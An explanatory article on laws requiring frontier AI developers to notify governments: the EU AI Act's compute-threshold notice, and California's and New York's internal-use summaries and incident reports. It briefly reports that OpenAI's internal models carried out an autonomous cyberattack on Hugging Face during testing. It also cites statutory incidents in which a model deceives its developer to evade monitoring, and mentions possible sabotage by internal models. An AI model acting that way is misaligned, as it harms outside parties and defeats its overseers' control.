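# Legal duties to notify governments before a frontier AI model is released

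## From training run to release: the stages and the three laws

Three laws require the companies that build the most advanced AI models to report to a government about those models before releasing them, or even if they never release them. The European Union's AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model reaches a certain scale. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to send the state periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) repeats most of California's duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

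"Frontier model" is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A company's staff have often worked with such a model for weeks or months before customers can use it, and much of the argument over the three laws concerns what a government can learn during that time.

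### How a model reaches the public

Developing a new model starts with deciding how much computing to use, on which machines, and when to begin. Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and all three laws use the total number used in training to identify the models they cover. Safety can affect even these early decisions. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

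Training comes next, beginning with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection of it. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for passing tests and makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Throughout training they save copies of the model, called snapshots, and a late snapshot is already a working model.

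Evaluation means measuring what the model can do and how it behaves. Testers check for abilities such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some of these tests need a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide the underlying ability. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which Anthropic gave people a helpful-only snapshot of its model Claude Mythos Preview to see how much it helped them with virology protocols. The comparison groups had either an older model or no AI.

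Internal use begins when a model starts performing tasks and producing value inside the company that made it, which is how Kwon and Casper (2026) separate it from development in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The tasks include writing code, generating training data and evaluating other models. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite both examples in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* and also argue that internal use continues after release. A company may keep using a public model for sensitive work in-house, perhaps with wider access or weaker filters than its customers get.

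Before general release, a developer may give a model to a few outsiders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. In June, it made Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class, generally available, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model.

These stages can overlap. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document published with the model), quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), staff increasingly used snapshots of the model during late-stage training. Some models never reach the last stage. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called "Model 2". Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model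 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell them.

### How long models stay inside

The most cited example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had for about six months before launching it in 2023. The best-dated recent case is Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues report that it became available internally on 24 February 2026 and was announced six weeks later, on 7 April. The gap is longer if measured to public release. Only selected partners got Mythos Preview in April, and the public got a model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff first had one.

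The length of internal use before release is less clear for other models. Pistillo finds signs of such use in the 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but no durations. Anthropic also reported on its monitoring of internal deployment in the July system card for Claude Opus 5. Delaney and colleagues give three weeks for GPT-5, but they add in a note that this is only how long METR, an independent evaluator, had access before launch, so OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer.

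Delaney and colleagues infer from this record that the internal period has shortened since GPT-4, though they concede that its exact length is often unknown. Their inference is probably right, but it rests on a handful of models and on dates that the companies chose to disclose.

Whether the trend will last is in dispute. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. A public release requires misuse filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners and legal review that internal use does not, so a company racing to build the next model has reason to skip a public release. Patel also points out that when progress speeds up, the same delay leaves the public further behind in ability. Delaney and colleagues add a commercial motive for keeping a model internal, since one that accelerates AI research would also help rivals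 if they could buy access to it.

These arguments rest on incentives, and the few cases with known dates suggest the opposite when measured in calendar time. But there are signs of a change in late 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff want to keep future frontier models internal permanently. If that view prevailed, any duty that begins at release would never apply to the most capable systems.

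"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Outsiders have a stake in how a company uses its internal models because these often run under looser restrictions than the products it sells. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that comply with any request, and permissions no customer would get: to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. An error or deliberate sabotage inside the company can therefore harm people outside it. Staff use these models to build the next ones, so a fault in the data or code that one model produces may carry over into a successor that millions of people use. Internal models can also cause harm directly. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous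 cyberattack on its systems, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out during internal testing.

### Five kinds of duty

The word "notification" covers several different legal duties, and much confusion about the three laws comes from running them together.

A notice informs a regulator of a fact, such as that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company can carry on while the regulator reads it. Article 52 of the AI Act requires this kind of notice. A provider (the EU's word for a company that develops a model and markets it under its own name) has two weeks to send it and does not have to hold the model back during that time. The internal-use summaries in California and New York are also notices, but they are due on a regular schedule, by default every three months. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to outside partners in six weeks, so a model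 could make that move between two summaries.

Both state laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, meaning their written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. They also require a published transparency report on each new frontier model before or at deployment. Both statutes define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a model that never leaves the company does not need a transparency report.

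Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident on the statutes' shared list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

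Under a notice rule with a waiting period, a company files its notice and may not release the product until a fixed time has passed, which gives the regulator a chance to object before release. None of the three laws has such a rule. A waiting period could also apply to something other than release. Patel describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have access to the model throughout that time.

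Under a licensing system, a company may not act until an authority has agreed. New York's rule somewhat resembles a licence but is better described as registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The items the statute lists for that statement are names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, none of which concern the safety of a particular model.

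Regulators can be involved much earlier, as they are in other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which send trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. AI regulation, in their view, mostly takes the opposite approach and attaches the main obligations to release.

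### The three laws side by side

The AI Act dates from 13 June 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models, including the duty to give notice, applied only from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. California's governor approved the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, calls the California law the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York's governor signed an early version of the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The table follows the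 Act's amended text.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 13 June 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 |
| In force | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Frontier developers; internal-use summaries only from those with group revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
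| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Recipient | European Commission, through its AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What is sent | Notice that a model meets the threshold | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Internal-use summaries; incident reports; disclosure statement |
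| When | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Summaries every three months or on a schedule the office accepts; incidents within 72 hours; statement renewed at least every two years |

The state laws' computing threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU's presumption and outside both state laws, however capable it is. The state laws also count the computing a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can start below their threshold and cross it afterwards.

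Company size matters only in the two states, where a smaller frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents but does not have to submit internal-use summaries. Both state statutes define a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. A company can therefore become one on the first day of a training run, months before the model is finished, although neither state requires it to report that the run has begun.

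## The EU notice: a compute threshold and a two-week clock

Of the three laws, only the EU's can require a company to report a model before training starts. Article 51 of the AI Act defines which models are covered, and Article 52 sets the procedure. Much of the detail, including when a notice is due, comes from the European Commission's interpretation of the two articles. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that interpretation is right.

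### A capability test measured in computing

Article 51 creates the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the text in force on 27 July 2026, published on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the standard rises as the best models improve.

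That definition contains no number, and nobody can test a model before it exists. The Act therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computing used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

The model must also be general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Narrow models are an exception, so a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. The models behind products such as ChatGPT clearly qualify.

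Article 52 (text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page) requires the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". Taken literally, this covers a model that matches the world's best after only 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. But a footnote in the Commission's guidelines limits the trigger to compute until the Commission adopts new thresholds or benchmarks. Under this reading, a provider must notify only if its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or if it modifies another company's high-impact model using more than a certain amount of compute. The 8 × 10^24 FLOP model can then belong to the systemic-risk category without anyone having to report it.

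### When the two weeks begin

The clock starts when a model crosses the threshold, or earlier, when "it becomes known that it will be met". The Act's preamble, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, explains the earlier start. Training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning, and the developer allocates computing in advance, so it can know before training ends that the model will cross the threshold.

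The Commission's guidelines move the deadline even earlier. Because planning comes before the large pre-training run, the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before they start that run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to send the notice.

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of the peak. Together they perform

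20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second.

At that rate, the run reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days and 10^26 FLOP after about 145 days. Say the company plans a 150-day run, makes its estimate on 1 February 2027 and starts training on 1 March.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The company estimates a total of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the two weeks begin |
| 15 February | Last day for the notice |
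| 1 March | Pre-training starts |
| 15 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 March | Last day for the notice if only the actual crossing counted |
| 23 July | The run passes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York |
| 29 July | Pre-training ends |

The notice is due two weeks before training starts and more than five months before pre-training ends. The example assumes that the company intends to sell the model in the EU, though Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models a company never releases.

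A company that wanted to report as late as possible could put off its estimate until the day before the training run. The notice would then be due on 14 March, still a day before the model crossed the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 of the same chips, however, would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days, so a company that delayed its estimate in the same way could cross the threshold before its notice was due.

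The start of the two-week period is the least clear part of the rule. Companies settle their plans gradually as they buy chips, approve budgets and revise the design, and outsiders cannot see on which day exceeding 10^25 FLOP became the plan. The wording also leaves room for argument. Article 52 applies when it is known that the threshold "will be met", while the Commission asks for a notice once the provider can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". A company that expected to cancel half its planned runs might defend waiting, but that would be harder once training had begun and the end date was set.

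According to Recital 112, the early date lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate which ones are coming to market, and lets providers start talking to the office early. The recital describes early notice as especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because safety measures may be harder to apply after the release, when the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

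### Counting the operations

A provider may choose how to estimate its compute, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate within 30%. An annex to the Commission's guidelines describes two methods.

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (*N*) by the length of use in seconds (*L*), the peak speed of each chip (*H*) and the average share of that speed actually achieved (*U*):

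C = N × L × H × U

The example above uses this calculation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. All operations count equally, whether the chips use high-precision numbers or shorter, faster formats.

The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, the annex gives the approximation

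C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments it trains on. The 6 arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about

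6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The cluster in the first example would need 39 days for this. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the full parameter count would give too high a figure.

The formula also shows why the law does not set a limit on model size instead. One of the small models the Commission used to illustrate the method has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about an eleventh as much text.

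The 30% margin makes no difference to the 300-billion-parameter model, whose true figure would lie between about 1.9 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, entirely above the threshold. The margin matters when an estimate is close to the threshold, since an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could mean a true total of 1.04 × 10^25. A provider with such an estimate has to document its assumptions and keep monitoring its compute use, and must notify once it can see that the model will cross the threshold.

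Deciding which computing to include is harder. The Act refers to a cumulative amount, and its preamble counts everything meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company has a model write 100 practice problems and keeps the best ten for training, the computing for all 100 counts, because the model had to write all 100 for the company to find those ten. A company that merges several models, or starts from the weights of an existing one, also has to count the computing that went into those models.

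The total excludes compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, because they measure a model without improving it. It also excludes research experiments whose only result is what the staff learned, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt too, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

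The most consequential exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, so the smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability while its official total stays low.

### Later versions of a notified model

After first training a model, developers usually add rounds of reinforcement learning, extend how much text it can process at once, and sell the results under new version numbers. Article 52 has no rule on whether these versions need a new notice, so the answer depends on what counts as one model.

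The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when the large pre-training run begins, and it treats everything the provider later does with the product of that run, before or after release, as part of the same model. So a new version built on a notified pre-training run needs no new notice, however much better it is, but a model from a new pre-training run does need one. Product names do not show which case applies, because a company can give a new number to a model built on an old base.

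An outside company that modifies someone else's model faces a stricter rule. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. For the 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP model above, a third is 9 × 10^24. A start-up that uses more than this on further training has to notify, while the original developer could use ten times as much on the same base without having to do so.

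Further training can push a model over the threshold after its initial release. A company might pre-train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which requires no notice, then spend another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning a year later. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, and the two weeks run from when the company could foresee that it would. The Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to keep counting compute throughout a model's life.

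The Commission's definition does not settle whether a company creates a new model when it begins a second large pre-training run from the weights of an earlier one. The compute from the first run counts towards the total, but the result could be treated as the same model, because the work is downstream of the first run, or as a new model, because the second run is a large pre-training run of its own. Sending a second notice would take the company little effort and would be the safer course.

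Because this notion of a model is so broad, the AI Office receives a notice only at the start of a family of products. It learns that a base model is coming, but has to rely on other sources, such as the Model Reports under the EU's Code of Practice, to learn when that model has become far more capable.

### What a notice contains

A notice can be very short. Article 52 requires the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Under the Commission's guidelines, this mainly means the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. For the second worked example, the core of the notice would be "2.7 × 10^25 FLOP", followed by the formula and the numbers used in it. The provider does not have to include a release date, test results or an account of the model's dangers, and most of this information does not exist yet when many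 notices are due.

Providers, or their representatives in the EU, file through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the longer guidelines, they must also use it for incident reports, requests for reassessment and documents under the Code of Practice. An older copy of that page from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, also titled *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives only an e-mail address at the AI Office.

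### Arguing that a model is not dangerous

A provider can argue in its notice that its model does not present systemic risk even though it is over the threshold. Under Article 52, such cases are exceptional, and the provider carries the burden of proof.

The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer of the 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP model could submit its scores on standard tests alongside those of the leading models or, if training has not finished, forecasts extrapolated from smaller models. The European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will be able to use. It will also consider how far the computing exceeds the threshold when it decides. For any given amount of computing, this argument gets easier to make as the leading models improve, because "most advanced" is judged relative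 to them.

A provider cannot use safeguards to argue that its model does not pose a risk. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, the Commission treats the model as posing that risk even if its filters block such requests. It considers the filters part of how the provider must manage the risk.

Submitting arguments does not suspend any duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft and hear its reply. A rejection confirms that the systemic-risk duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end only on the day the provider learns of the decision.

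An acceptance is also conditional. If the facts behind it change substantially, or prove incomplete or wrong, the provider must notify again and the Commission can reverse its decision. This condition is needed because the notice comes early. A company that seeks an exemption before training is relying on a forecast, and models have repeatedly turned out more capable than their developers expected.

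### Models the Commission was not told about

If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk. The provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria are in an annex to the Act. According to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, they include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the amount of computing and the kinds of input and output. The provider's duties for a designated model start only when it learns of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after each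 refusal.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or on an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel may send an alert under Article 90 when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened tools for whistleblowers and complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

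Designation could cover an efficient model that nobody has to report, but probably too late to give the advance warning that recital 112 describes. The panel can hardly suspect a model it has never heard of, so unless an insider speaks up, the evidence will usually come from a product already on sale.

### Is computing a good trigger?

The main argument for a compute threshold is timing. If a law requires notice before training, the threshold must rely on a quantity available by then, and test scores are not yet available. A developer knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, so it can calculate the total compute in an afternoon, without agreeing with the regulator on which tests matter. A single number is also hard to misunderstand. Even a good capability test would delay the notice by months, and staff might already be using snapshots of the model by then.

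The compute threshold is a much weaker measure of what a model can do. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other criteria.

One weakness of the threshold is that better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute. If researchers found a way to match the 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP model with a third of the compute, the new model would need only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Article 51 provides for this by naming algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the figure.

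Another is that developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question after training. The Act counts only computing done before deployment, so a model that works on a problem for an hour can have the same official total as one that answers in a second, although it may solve problems the faster one cannot.

Distillation weakens the link further, though less when a company distils its own model. The Commission's broad concept of a model may cover both the parent and its smaller copy, in which case the parent's notice would serve for both. It would not cover a copy distilled by a rival company, so that copy could approach the frontier without anyone giving notice of it.

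The threshold also covers too many models. It stays fixed at 10^25 FLOP while the most advanced models use more and more compute, so a growing share of the models above it will be ordinary ones. This hardly matters for the notice alone, since reporting one figure takes little work. But the same presumption also triggers duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents, which are expensive for a company years behind the leaders.

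These errors mainly affect smaller developers and those who copy. A leading company that plans a run of 10^26 FLOP is at ten times the threshold, and no plausible improvement in its methods during the run will bring it below. The trigger will probably work for some time for the models that worry regulators most, but regulators cannot use it to decide which of the notified models deserves attention first.

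Another objection is that the Commission has to take the figure on trust. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. In the letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about computing use. Verification looks more achievable for computing than for most safety claims, because chips, electricity and weeks of running time leave invoices and logs, and the hardware-based formula requires little other data. A company that never sends a notice is harder to catch, because the Commission would first have to know which logs to ask for.

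### Whether the threshold has changed

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but do not have to approve.

The threshold was still 10^25 in the summer of 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes in an October 2026 update that the EU amended the Act that year. The Commission's online edition includes the July amendments and marks the passages they changed, but it marks none in Articles 51 and 52. A new threshold does not seem to have been an early priority. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reports that for 2026 the Commission focused on procedural rules for general-purpose models,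 regulatory sandboxes and the AI Office's role in market surveillance.

Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss more distilled and efficient ones. Lowering it would do the reverse. Adding a benchmark could help with both problems, but notice would come later for any model that only the benchmark catches.

### What is known of the notices so far

The first notices were due by 16 August 2025. The European Commission gave providers two weeks from 2 August, when the duties began to apply, to report any model with systemic risk that they had trained, were training or planned to train for later release. For models already on the market before the duties applied, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the absence of a notice for an older model does not show that its provider broke the rules.

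The number of notices received is not publicly known. The European Commission's page on the powers it gained in August 2026, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says only that the AI Office has been receiving information since the previous year and has held technical talks with providers. Article 52 requires a published list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

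Some indirect evidence suggests that the AI Office knows which providers have systemic-risk models. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, reports that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office must have had a way to identify them, though it may not have relied on notices. It has shared little of this with the public. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, journalists asked which versions of the models were available in the EU. The Commission declined to comment, according to the German news site heise, cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

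## When internal use or limited access counts as release

The EU AI Act imposes its duties for models on providers, and a developer becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. Crossing the compute threshold is therefore not enough to make a company owe the EU a notice. California and New York tie their transparency reports to deploying a model. A public launch clearly counts as both placing on the market and deploying. It is less clear whether either term covers a model used only by the company's own staff, or one that a handful of outsiders can access.

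### Three definitions

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, to whoever will use it or "for own use in the Union", for the purpose its provider intends.

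The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model with further components added, such as a user interface. A company can put only a system into service. For models, the clause on the Act's scope mentions only placing on the market. The text therefore expressly covers a company's own use of a system but does not mention its own use of a model, and most of the dispute over internal use comes from this omission.

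Under the state laws, a company deploys a model only if it gives a third party access, so the company's own use never counts as deployment. The terms are easy to confuse because the EU Act calls anyone who uses an AI system professionally a "deployer". A company whose engineers in Paris use its unreleased coding tool may be a deployer under the EU Act without having deployed anything under California law.

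| | Placing on the market (EU) | Putting into service (EU) | Deploying (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Models and systems | Systems only | Frontier models |
| What the company does | Supplies it on the Union market for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity | Supplies it for first use, to a user or to itself | Makes it available to a third party |
| The company's own use | Disputed | Included | Excluded |
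| Access for testing | No exception in the definition, but other provisions exempt work before release | As for placing on the market | Excluded if developing or evaluating the model is the main purpose |

### The wide reading of "placing on the market"

Pistillo sets out two arguments that EU law reaches a model used only inside the company that made it. One of them relies on a wide reading of "placing on the market":

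1. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use there in the course of a commercial activity.
2. The Act does not define "supply". EU product laws treat it as much the same thing as making a product available, which a company can do for its own staff.
3. A commercial activity need not involve a sale. In the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, the term means providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's regulation on deforestation extends it to use in a trader's own business.
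4. Engineers who write a company's software with a model are using it in the company's business.
5. A company that gives its EU staff a model has therefore placed that model on the market.

The step about supply is the weakest. In ordinary language, a company that lets its engineers use its own tool has not supplied anyone. Pistillo doubts that counting internal use as supply fits the natural meaning of the phrase, and sees that it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Lawmakers presumably had a reason for including "own use" in the definition of putting into service but not in the definition of placing on the market.

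However, according to Cooley's *The New Blue EU Updates Key Blue Guide to Products Laws* (2022), the current edition of the Blue Guide keeps its long-standing position that a company making a product for its own use does not place it on the market. Cooley adds that this appears to conflict with a passage about employees in the same edition. This matters for AI because the European Commission wants companies to interpret its examples of placing a model on the market in line with the Blue Guide.

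### The argument from recital 97

Pistillo finds his other argument more persuasive. It accepts that the Act expressly covers own use only for systems, and then extends the result to the model inside the system:

1. A bare model is of little use to a company. To write code or run experiments it needs an interface, tools and permissions, and with these it becomes an AI system.
2. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union, for its intended purpose. If the company intends the system for internal coding, then internal coding is that purpose.
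3. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* covers a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. In that case, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. A model inside an internal tool that EU staff use is therefore on the market in the legal sense, and the duties for models apply to it.

Pistillo's examples include AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. The company used it to make its data centres, chip designs and training runs more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. A tool like this is clearly more than a model alone.

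Pistillo also argues that exempting internal systems built on general-purpose models would have an odd result. The Act would still cover internal systems built on narrower and usually less capable models, but not the ones most likely to pose a systemic risk. He notes, however, that lawmakers may have wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models.

The argument is vulnerable because it depends on recital 97. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a broad reading of recital 109, which might otherwise widen the exemption for scientific research. A company could use the same rule against him, arguing that Article 2 mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, so a recital cannot add it. Pistillo can reply that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, which recitals are allowed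 to do. Both positions are defensible, and no court has chosen between them.

### The exception for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also makes an exception for a company that uses its own model for "purely internal processes". The duties for models do not apply if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

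The Commission's guidelines turn this exception into a rule about what is covered. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that either are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect people's rights in the Union. Pistillo cites this example to support the wide reading, but quotes only the words about internal processes, without these conditions. The full example supports that reading less, since it implies that some internal use does not count.

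A model that only drafts the minutes of staff meetings probably falls under the exception. A model that screens job applicants does not, because it affects their rights. A model that checks customers' requests for misuse also falls outside the exception if the company could not safely offer its service without those checks.

The hardest and most important case is a model that writes code and generates training data for the company's next product. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. It is hard to call work on that scale inessential. But the guidelines do not define "essential", so a company could argue that it means indispensable, and that its engineers could do the same work more slowly with an older model that is already public.

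The exception may not be available for models with systemic risk. The next sentence of the recital says that, because of the harm these models could do, they "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the exception does not apply to them, or only that they must meet whatever duties apply once they are on the market, which would add nothing for a model that is not. The stricter reading seems more natural, because the sentence comes directly after the exception and gives the danger of these models as its reason. However, the Commission's example does not treat them differently from other models.

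### The exemptions for research and development

A company could also argue that its internal use of a new model is research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The exclusion does not settle the dispute, because it ends once a model is on the market, and the two sides disagree about whether internal use puts it there.

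The wording of the exclusion also varies, because Recital 97 limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities and the article does not. If researchers experiment with a model while the finance department uses it for forecasts, the company would lose the exclusion under the recital's wording but might keep it under the article's.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company has developed and put into service specifically and solely for scientific research and development. The Act's preamble separately exempts product-oriented research, but only until the resulting model or system is on the market or in service. Whether a model that does AI research qualifies for the scientific exemption therefore depends on how scientific research is distinguished from product development.

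Pistillo bases that boundary on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up production. He derives a test of scale and purpose from this. Under that test, training a model to misbehave in a laboratory to study the misbehaviour is scientific research, while using a model to get more work out of the company's chips is product development.

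Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project. The EU's data-protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A general discovery about how models learn can become part of next year's product. Even so, the exemption will rarely apply to a frontier model, because the company must have built the model only for science and must use it only for that purpose.

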